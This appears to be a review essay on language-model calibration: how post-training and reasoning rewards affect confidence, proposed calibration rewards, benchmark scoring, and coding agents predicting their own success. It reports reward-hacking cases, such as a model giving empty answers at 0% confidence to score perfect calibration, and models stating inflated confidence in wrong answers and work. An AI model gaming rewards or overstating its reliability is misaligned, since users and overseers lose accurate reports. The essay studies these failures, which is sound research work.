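The best-known example, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), predates the theory. The pre-trained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and post-training made it significantly less calibrated. The base and post-trained versions were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so post-training probably did not trade calibration for better answers. The result fits the theory well, but OpenAI published too little about the training to show which part of it reduced calibration.

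*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to medical licensing questions to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. The researchers suggested that calibration may improve with scale. But OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from other differences between the two models.

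*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides a better comparison. It tested a small and a large model from each of three families on MMLU, before and after post-training. The last column is the share of questions the assistant got wrong.

| Model | ECE, base model | ECE, assistant | Error rate, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
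| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.07 | 0.17 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.11 | 21% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.04 | 0.14 | 17% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.42 | 42% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.10 | 0.25 | 26% |

Size barely improved calibration in the base models, and the larger Gemma was worse calibrated than the smaller one. The larger assistants look much better calibrated than the smaller ones, which might suggest that post-training hurts calibration but scale gradually undoes the harm.

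I doubt the table supports this, though, because a model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate. At both sizes, calibration error is close to that limit for the Gemma assistants, more than 80% of it for the Qwen assistants, and a little over half of it for the Llama assistants. So the larger assistants seem to be better calibrated mainly because they make fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same pattern in their overconfident models, where calibration had little relation to accuracy beyond this limit.

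Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also separated the effect of post-training from that of the accompanying chat format. On average, post-training added about 13 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added less than 3 more. The models also rated the same answer as more likely to be correct when the conversation showed it as their own than when it showed it as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore makes its confidence better calibrated, with no retraining.

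### Does post-training lose information or only distort it?

Overconfidence that inflates all of a model's confidence scores in the same way is easy to correct, as the temperature adjustment in the 2022 study showed. It would be much worse if post-training made those scores less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took 12 answers to each question and measured how widely the answers varied in meaning. They call the result calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The base model scored 0.875 on TriviaQA and 0.778 on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), compared with 0.792 and 0.681 for the chat model. Applying a temperature to the finished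 scores could not close that gap, because it would not change their order.

But some of the information was recoverable. When the researchers spread the 12 samples over six phrasings of each question, the chat model's scores rose to 0.836 and 0.731 while the base model's hardly changed, which roughly halved the gap. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording of the question, and repeating a single wording hid much of its uncertainty.

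*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) offers a plausible reason, which is that these models can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When asked to pick A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it picked A in all 200 calls, yet it could state the 70/30 split correctly. The prompt contained those numbers, so a test on 100 survey questions is more persuasive. GPT-4o's direct estimate of how Americans had answered was about twice as close to the real results as the total it produced by playing one respondent at a time.

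If an assistant gives the same answer nearly every time whether or not it is sure, the consistency of its answers is a poor guide to what it knows. Other signals may still work, so the Llama 2 result alone does not show that post-training destroys self-knowledge.

The July 2026 evidence is harder to interpret. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama with a version that had received further RLHF. It measured confidence by the agreement among 16 answers, and calibration by a variant of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap. The calibration error fell slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. Calibration error alone would have suggested that RLHF had helped.

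I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison. The starting model's scores are identical to those the paper lists for an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the experiment seems to have applied more RLHF to an existing assistant, not to a base model. It also used only 200 questions. If the models got one in five right, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05, and a drop of 0.09 could easily be noise.

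The same group found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. This need not contradict the third prediction, that reasoning removes a reason for calibration, because this assistant had probably already lost that reason in post-training. In base models, reasoning lowered confidence relative to accuracy. The same shift would improve the calibration of an overconfident assistant, but only by luck, because no mechanism would be matching its confidence to its accuracy.

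Larger models did not do much better here either. Four Llama assistants with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters had errors of 0.400, 0.364, 0.271 and 0.365.

Matta and colleagues ran their main experiments on 1,500 questions with a Qwen model that had undergone reasoning training. Agreement among the model's answers was still quite informative, with an AUROC of 0.825, while its stated percentages were nearly always close to 100% and scored only 0.559. On two-step questions, telling the model the answer to the first step should never lower its agreement-based confidence in the rest, but it did in 31% of cases. Such a model can be tolerably calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't behave like a coherent set of probabilities.

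### Supervised fine-tuning is a problem for the theory

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses examples of good replies, has the same kind of loss as pre-training, so on a simple reading of the theory it should do little harm to calibration. One of Nakkiran and colleagues' own comparisons supports this. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also been through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to favor the reply people preferred from each pair.

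Other evidence points the other way. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of its training, and measured how far its answers strayed from a requested set of probabilities, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 40% of the total rise. The distance for a later Mistral model, which its developer describes as fine-tuned without RLHF, rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

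More training is not harmful in itself. A Qwen model with continued pre-training on code did slightly better than its base model, with a distance of 0.168 against 0.203 (lower is better), while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. The researchers also added different fractions of the weight changes from fine-tuning to a base model, and the distance grew with the fraction.

I think the theory can survive this, but only under its stated and easily overlooked condition that the test data resemble the training data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to match a small set of example replies, whereas the tests use trivia or exam questions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar explanation, treating the fine-tuning examples and the test questions as different kinds of data. Its experiments also suggest a partial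 remedy, label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on alternatives to the given text. This reduced calibration error for every model and dataset tried, with little loss of accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues seem to have moved toward this view too. They attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning in their first abstract, and to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference.

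### What follows for extrapolation

If the theory is roughly right, calibration depends on what a model was trained to do and hardly at all on how well it does it. A small base model with a poor loss can be well calibrated, because calibration only requires that no *easy* improvement remains. This weakens the argument that GPT-4.5 should know itself better than o3 because its loss is lower. Loss is very predictable, and OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But we can learn little about a future base model's calibration from a forecast of its loss, and almost nothing about the calibration of an assistant made from it by training on rewards.

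The 2022 size trend for base models does not carry over to today's assistants. Each new post-training method could improve or worsen calibration, and we can only find out by measuring it.

The theory also doesn't explain discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The hypothetical model A, which assigns 70% to everything, fits the theory perfectly. Larger models may well be better at discrimination, as Kadavath and colleagues found, but that needs separate evidence and a separate explanation.

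Testing whether a model can predict its own answers requires no answer key, so in principle one could run the test on open scientific questions. But under the theory, a good result guarantees only that the model's confidence matches how often its answers would match the text it learned from. Where that text is reliable, the model is also calibrated about the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that the guarantee may fail on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. If nobody has ever answered a question, there is no text for the model to be calibrated against.

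## Reasoning models: rewards for correct answers and rewards for calibrated confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues traced the calibration of base models to a training loss that penalizes misplaced confidence. Standard reasoning training has no such penalty. It gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right. If it guesses, it earns on average

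$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$$

If a model's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, it earns 0 for writing "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average, so a model that maximizes this reward never abstains.

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whatever confidence the model states. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to keep its stated confidence accurate, or to correct it if it starts out inaccurate.

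A penalty for wrong answers would make abstaining better than guessing when the model's chance of being correct is too low. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, a guess with chance $p$ of being correct earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which beats abstaining only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 1$, the model should answer only if its chance is above 50%, and with $k = 9$, only if it is above 90%.

### Tests with the same flaw

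Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models score a wrong answer the same as an abstention. They compare two models that differ only in what they do when unsure: one admits it and the other guesses. If both know 70 answers out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly, the model that abstains scores 70, while the guesser scores about 73 and ranks higher despite making about 27 confident errors.

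*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (fixing real software) and HLE (very hard academic questions).

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech also prove that pre-training should produce errors even if every document in the training data is accurate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

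This is compatible with good calibration. A base model that spreads its probability over many dates may be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who samples a single reply gets one specific date that is probably wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers who optimize for the usual scores have no incentive to do this. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

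They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored. They think adding more hallucination tests would achieve little, because a few tests that reward honesty can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Their argument establishes that guessing is the best policy under the current scoring, but we need training experiments to measure how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from developers chasing scores.

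### A price for misplaced confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran such experiments at MIT. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

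$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The first term is the standard reward and the second is the Brier score for a single answer.

Let $p$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The squared error is $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so its average is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's choice of $q$ affects only $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Putting the two terms of the reward together gives an average of

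$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Now a model with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average if it states 10%, and loses 0.80 on average if it states 100%. An honest report earns $p^2$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of being correct. This reward rises with $p$, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be correct.

The correctness term is essential because without it the best possible average reward is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect score by deliberately answering badly and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already learned to answer well, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration was perfect.

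A scoring rule can reward calibrated confidence and still encourage wrong answers. The logarithmic loss is proper, like the squared error, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If it replaces the squared error, an honest answer needs roughly a 65% chance of being right before it earns more than a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. In a game testing this, the model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained with the logarithmic rule gave an invalid option at 0% confidence nearly every time, while the one trained with the squared error was right on 34.4% of draws. The logarithmic version did not collapse in this way on ordinary questions.

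### Results in and out of the training domain

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters. In one, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They sometimes removed one or both paragraphs so that the training data would include questions the model could not reliably answer. In the other, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested each model on similar questions and on five or six datasets of other kinds, such as trivia, science and common sense.

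| Training questions | Method | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | AUROC, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
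| Mathematics | Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Standard reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After standard training on HotpotQA, the model got 37% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. In other domains, it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.46. A model that claimed certainty about every answer would produce exactly these figures. The trained model's AUROC of 0.50 means that its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 during standard training only because it made fewer mistakes.

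The base model's stated percentages were also poorly calibrated. This is consistent with the good calibration of base models described earlier, because that concerned the probabilities implied by their answers. A model trained only to continue text has had little practice at putting a number on its own answer.

RLCR's calibration error was only 0.03, but its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. Giving every answer 62.1% confidence would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement came from matching the model's average confidence to its accuracy. The model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its AUROC was a modest 0.69. In other domains, the AUROC held up, but the calibration error was seven times as high.

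The reward reduced error more than the instruction to reflect did. When the researchers gave the standard model the same prompt to analyze its uncertainty, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A reward that gave half a point for abstaining also helped little, with an error of 0.31, presumably because it only teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

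They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the standard model's answers. This worked nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but its AUROC in other domains was only 0.58, against RLCR's 0.68. Training the same model to answer and to assess its answers seems to help.

The results also held for two other small models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B's error was 0.38 with standard training and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B's was 0.36 with standard training and 0.23 with RLCR. In other domains, the errors fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and from 0.29 to 0.17.

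Narrow training caused problems for one variant, which learned from 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis for mathematics before RLCR. It had the best calibration of the mathematics-trained models, but its accuracy in other domains dropped to 43.8%. The researchers read its replies and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer slot. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

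### Training agreement instead of percentages

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence as a number. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that an RLCR model stated different confidences in several replies that gave the same answer. They proposed training the answers themselves instead, so that agreement among repeated samples becomes a good measure of confidence.

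Their method samples eight attempts at each training question. Let $a$ be the share of the other seven attempts that agree with a given attempt. The reward is

$$R = y + \lambda\,\bigl[\,y\,a + (1-y)(1-a)\,\bigr]$$

The reward is higher when a right answer agrees with the other answers or a wrong answer disagrees with them. Over training, right answers should become more consistent and wrong ones more varied. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

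The correctness term again prevents a collapse. Suppose one attempt is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways. The agreement term alone gives the right attempt 0 and each wrong one 1, so it would train the model away from the only correct answer. With both terms, the right attempt gets 1 and each wrong one gets $\lambda$. This favors the right answer only while $\lambda$ is below 1, which in the main experiments is the first half of training. After that, the reward works slightly against lone right answers, which may partly explain why the method kept only about 70% of the accuracy gain from standard training on HotpotQA.

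Yu and colleagues took five post-trained models and trained them further on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, without the supporting paragraphs, so the models had to answer from memory. They then estimated confidence from how much 16 sampled answers agreed in meaning. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and three other question sets.

| Starting model | ECE, no further training | ECE, standard reward | ECE, agreement reward | AUROC, no further training | AUROC, standard reward | AUROC, agreement reward |
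|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.149 | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.130 | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.831 |

Standard training hardly improved or worsened the confidence implied by agreement among a model's answers. The harm that Damani and colleagues measured was to the percentages models state, so a reasoning model's distribution of answers may still contain information that its stated percentages don't convey. The training here was fairly light, though, and a developer's full reasoning training may have a different effect.

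The improvement also held when Yu and colleagues computed confidence from samples in four other ways, none of them used in training. The agreement reward beat both alternatives in 23 of 24 comparisons of average ECE and AUROC.

In the Qwen3 models, applying the agreement reward reduced calibration error more than increasing the model's size did. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters lowered the error from 0.273 to 0.196, while applying the reward to the smaller model lowered it to 0.149. Two sizes from one family can't establish a trend, and Yu and colleagues used a lower $\lambda$ for the smaller model because the usual range reduced its accuracy.

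When Yu and colleagues trained the same models with RLCR, the average calibration error was 0.344 on the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.407 on the 32-billion one, worse than with no further training. The comparison is not quite fair, because it compares RLCR's stated percentages with agreement among samples. The RLCR models had also trained with supporting paragraphs but were tested without them. In a separate test that included the paragraphs, RLCR on the 7-billion Qwen model had an average error of 0.101, compared with 0.141 for the starting model and 0.085 for the agreement reward. RLCR's benefits apparently depend a good deal on how closely the test resembles the training.

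The agreement reward is also limited, because it needs a way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Comparing 16 short answers takes 120 pairwise judgments. Yu and colleagues tested only short answers, and judging whether two long essays or programs agree is harder.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

Developers are unlikely to adopt calibration training if it makes their models noticeably worse at answering. Damani and colleagues' method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on questions like those in training. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found larger drops on six mathematics benchmarks, of about 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and more than 7 for a Llama model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

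One possible cause is the reward. Under standard training, improving the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% raises the average reward by 0.1. Under RLCR, an honest model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so the same improvement raises its reward by only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by 0.17. RLCR therefore rewards a model less than standard training does for improving at questions it usually gets wrong.

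Lee and Lee have the model state two confidences, $c_a$ for its answer and $c_r$ for the reasoning behind it. They keep the RLCR reward for $c_a$ and subtract a penalty that depends on the outcome:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

When the answer is right, the two confidences should match. When it is wrong, training also penalizes the model for being confident in its reasoning. The table shows results after training on mathematics problems. The other domains are six sets of reasoning and factual questions.

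| Starting model | Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Standard reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Standard reward | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
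| Qwen3, 8 billion | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Standard reward | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama, 8 billion | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama, 8 billion | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5 and more than half of it for Llama, and it had the lowest calibration error throughout. But it barely improved discrimination in unfamiliar domains. Qwen2.5's AUROC there was 0.54, compared with 0.53 before any training, so its confidence percentages did almost nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

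Part of the calibration gain may come from a tilt in the reward. If both weights equal $\lambda$, a little calculus shows that the best answer confidence is

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\,p(1-p)}$$

which is below the true chance $p$ unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, an answer with a 50% chance does best at a stated 40%. So RL-ARC gives up the guarantee that honest confidence is optimal and pushes the numbers down a little. This helps when models are overconfident, as these were, but a model that was already well calibrated would become underconfident.

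### Does longer reasoning cause overconfidence?

The rewards above act during training, but developers and users also choose how long a finished model reasons. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) claim more specifically that, beyond some length, more reasoning makes a model more confident without making it more accurate. They suggest that a model commits to an answer early and mostly uses the rest of its reasoning to justify it.

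Researchers wrote 47 trick questions and asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer them with four amounts of reasoning, from none to a thorough check of several approaches. The figures below are for that model.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

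These results don't support the claim. Overconfidence was worst with no reasoning, and the longest reasoning had the smallest gap and the lowest ECE. The only sign of drift is the rise between light and medium reasoning, which could easily be noise because each setting had only about 40 to 50 usable answers per run.

The ECE column also can't be right. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall average but not in ECE. With no reasoning, the overall gap was 0.493, so the ECE on the same answers must be at least that large, but Hiremath and Hiremath report 0.044.

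Only 42% of replies were usable, and the authors acknowledge that a model may be more likely to give an unusable reply when it is unsure. They tested the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama only without reasoning. Their propositions about drift assume that the model never abandons its first answer, but accuracy rose by 28 points between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, so the model must often have switched to a better one. They also propose stopping the reasoning once stated confidence exceeds estimated accuracy by some margin, but they did not test this rule.

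The early-commitment mechanism could still be real. Damani and colleagues cite earlier work with mixed results. In that work, reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply in some tests, but reflection improved their calibration in others. The 2026 experiment is too weak to change the conclusion that the evidence is mixed.

### Calibration as a training choice

With the same base model, the same questions and nearly the same accuracy, a single term in the reward can determine whether a model's calibration error is 0.37 or 0.03. Future calibration depends on what developers choose to reward as well as on scale, so a curve of calibration against model size can't predict which result we will get.

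Scale may still matter, because larger models could have better internal evidence about which of their answers are right, and calibration training could then turn more of that evidence into accurate percentages. The modest AUROC figures suggest that the reward can correct a model's overall level of confidence more easily than it can give the model information it lacks.

Developers may well do some of this training, since users dislike confident errors and the training often reduces accuracy only slightly. But as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing, developers get little public credit for calibration. Judging by the arguments of Kalai and colleagues, changing the scoring could matter as much as inventing a better reward.

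None of these studies applied a calibration reward to a frontier-sized model. The largest model trained with one had 32 billion parameters, and its training set was 10,000 questions of a single type. Frontier developers apply far more reinforcement learning to many kinds of task at once, and it is unclear whether a calibration reward would still work when it competes with many others.

The tasks were also short. An answer was usually a name, a phrase or a number that could be graded with one check. An agent that works for hours makes many decisions before anyone can grade the result.

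The hardest gap to close is questions without checkable answers. Every reward in this section depends on $y$, the verdict on whether the answer is right, and cannot be computed without it. If a fallible grader supplies the verdict, the derivation still holds, but $p$ becomes the probability that the grader approves the answer. The model would then maximize its reward by stating high confidence in mistakes that its graders share. None of the studies tested this, since all of their questions came with answer keys.

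## Coding agents predicting whether they will succeed

Coding agents do much longer tasks than the short questions used to test calibration rewards. They read files, edit them and run commands, sometimes for dozens of steps. A failed attempt wastes time and money and sometimes does damage, so it would help if the agent could predict failure.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) ranked the models within each of three families, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, by their average score on four capability benchmarks. The more capable models in a family mostly did not predict their own success better than the less capable ones.

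### Estimates before the attempt

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. The model saw a problem and replied with only a percentage, its estimated chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. In a separate run, the model wrote the code and automated tests checked whether it worked. This is the P(IK) question from the 2022 Anthropic study, except that the model answers it in words.

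Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most were better than chance at separating the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with capability. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC seemed to rise. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so part of the Claude trend was catching up to the other families.

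Falling overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues define overconfidence as the average estimate minus the share of problems solved, so it can shrink just because a model makes fewer mistakes. The same is true of the larger assistants' calibration error on MMLU. The rising AUROC is better evidence because fewer mistakes alone wouldn't explain it.

The experiment can't show what Anthropic did differently, because successive Claude models differ in training as well as capability, and Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes. But if general capability were enough to produce self-knowledge, the GPT and Llama families should have shown the trend too.

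The researchers also had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem before estimating whether it would succeed. The results therefore reflect quick judgments, and a model that could think about a problem's difficulty without solving it might do better.

### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench problem. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it didn't. The model could see its earlier contracts and their results, and was prompted to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

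Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine offers, each either solvable or not, can form $2^9 = 512$ sequences, and they ran one trial for each. Half the offers at every position were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted or declined every offer would earn nothing on average.

Suppose a model gets ten such offers, can complete five, and gives all ten an 80% chance. By its own estimate each contract is worth

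$$0.8 \times \$1 - 0.2 \times \$1 = \$0.60$$

so it accepts all ten and expects to make $6. It wins five, loses five and earns nothing, whereas a model that could pick out the solvable ones would earn $5. Lowering the estimate to an accurate 50% wouldn't help, because every contract would then look worthless and the model would still have no way to choose among them.

Now suppose it gives 90% to four of the solvable contracts and two of the unsolvable ones, and 70% to the other four. Its AUROC is 0.70. It still accepts all ten contracts and earns nothing, because every estimate is above the 50% break-even point. If it cut every estimate by 30 points, or declined anything below 80%, it would accept six contracts, complete four and earn $2, even though its ability to rank the contracts would be the same.

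By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its earnings rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, with only slight gains in AUROC, and a few smaller models got worse at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models tended to learn more from their failures, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model lowered its average estimate of success to 50%, although each could solve only half of the problems.

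The choice of problems limits what this shows about self-knowledge. If every model solved one group and failed the other, a model could do well by recognizing which problems are hard for all of them, without knowing anything about its own strengths. The 676 problems that some models solved and others failed would have tested for that knowledge, but the contracts left them out.

### Were the decisions rational?

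Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided sensibly given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. They first checked whether each model accepted contracts when its estimated probability of success was above some cutoff and declined them when it was below. The cutoff could depend on how much money $w$ the model had made so far. One cutoff for each value of $w$ reproduced nearly all the decisions.

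They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cutoff $p$, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility $u$ must satisfy

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

which rearranges to

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl[u(w) - u(w-1)\bigr]$$

With a cutoff of 70%, gaining the next dollar counts only 3/7 as much as losing one. Every model was risk averse in this sense at every level of wealth. That explains why a modest drop in Sonnet 3.5's estimates caused it to accept far fewer contracts, since many of its estimates must have been not far above its cutoff.

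This test of rationality is fairly easy to pass. It requires utility to increase with money, but the second equation guarantees that for any cutoff strictly between 0 and 1. A model that accepts nearly everything also fits a low cutoff almost perfectly. And the models wrote their percentage immediately before their decision, in the same reply, so to be consistent they only had to make a decision that agreed with the number they had just written. The finding that bad estimates led to bad decisions seems right, but it gives limited support to the further claim that stated confidence reflects whatever would guide a model's choices when it isn't asked for a number.

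### Confidence during the work

The third experiment tested whether estimates improve once the agent has seen the code. It used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls (commands it could run), and it estimated its chance of success after each one and again after submitting. Barkan and colleagues told the agent in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. They ran ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, and this time left reasoning on in four of them.

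All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC. But their confidence on the tasks they would fail also kept rising slowly, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting level. Most OpenAI models improved as they worked. Four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first step.

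Reasoning models did no better than the other models and sometimes did worse, as one would expect from the standard reward, which ignores a model's confidence. The researchers had thought reasoning models would do better because their training would teach them to notice mistakes and correct course.

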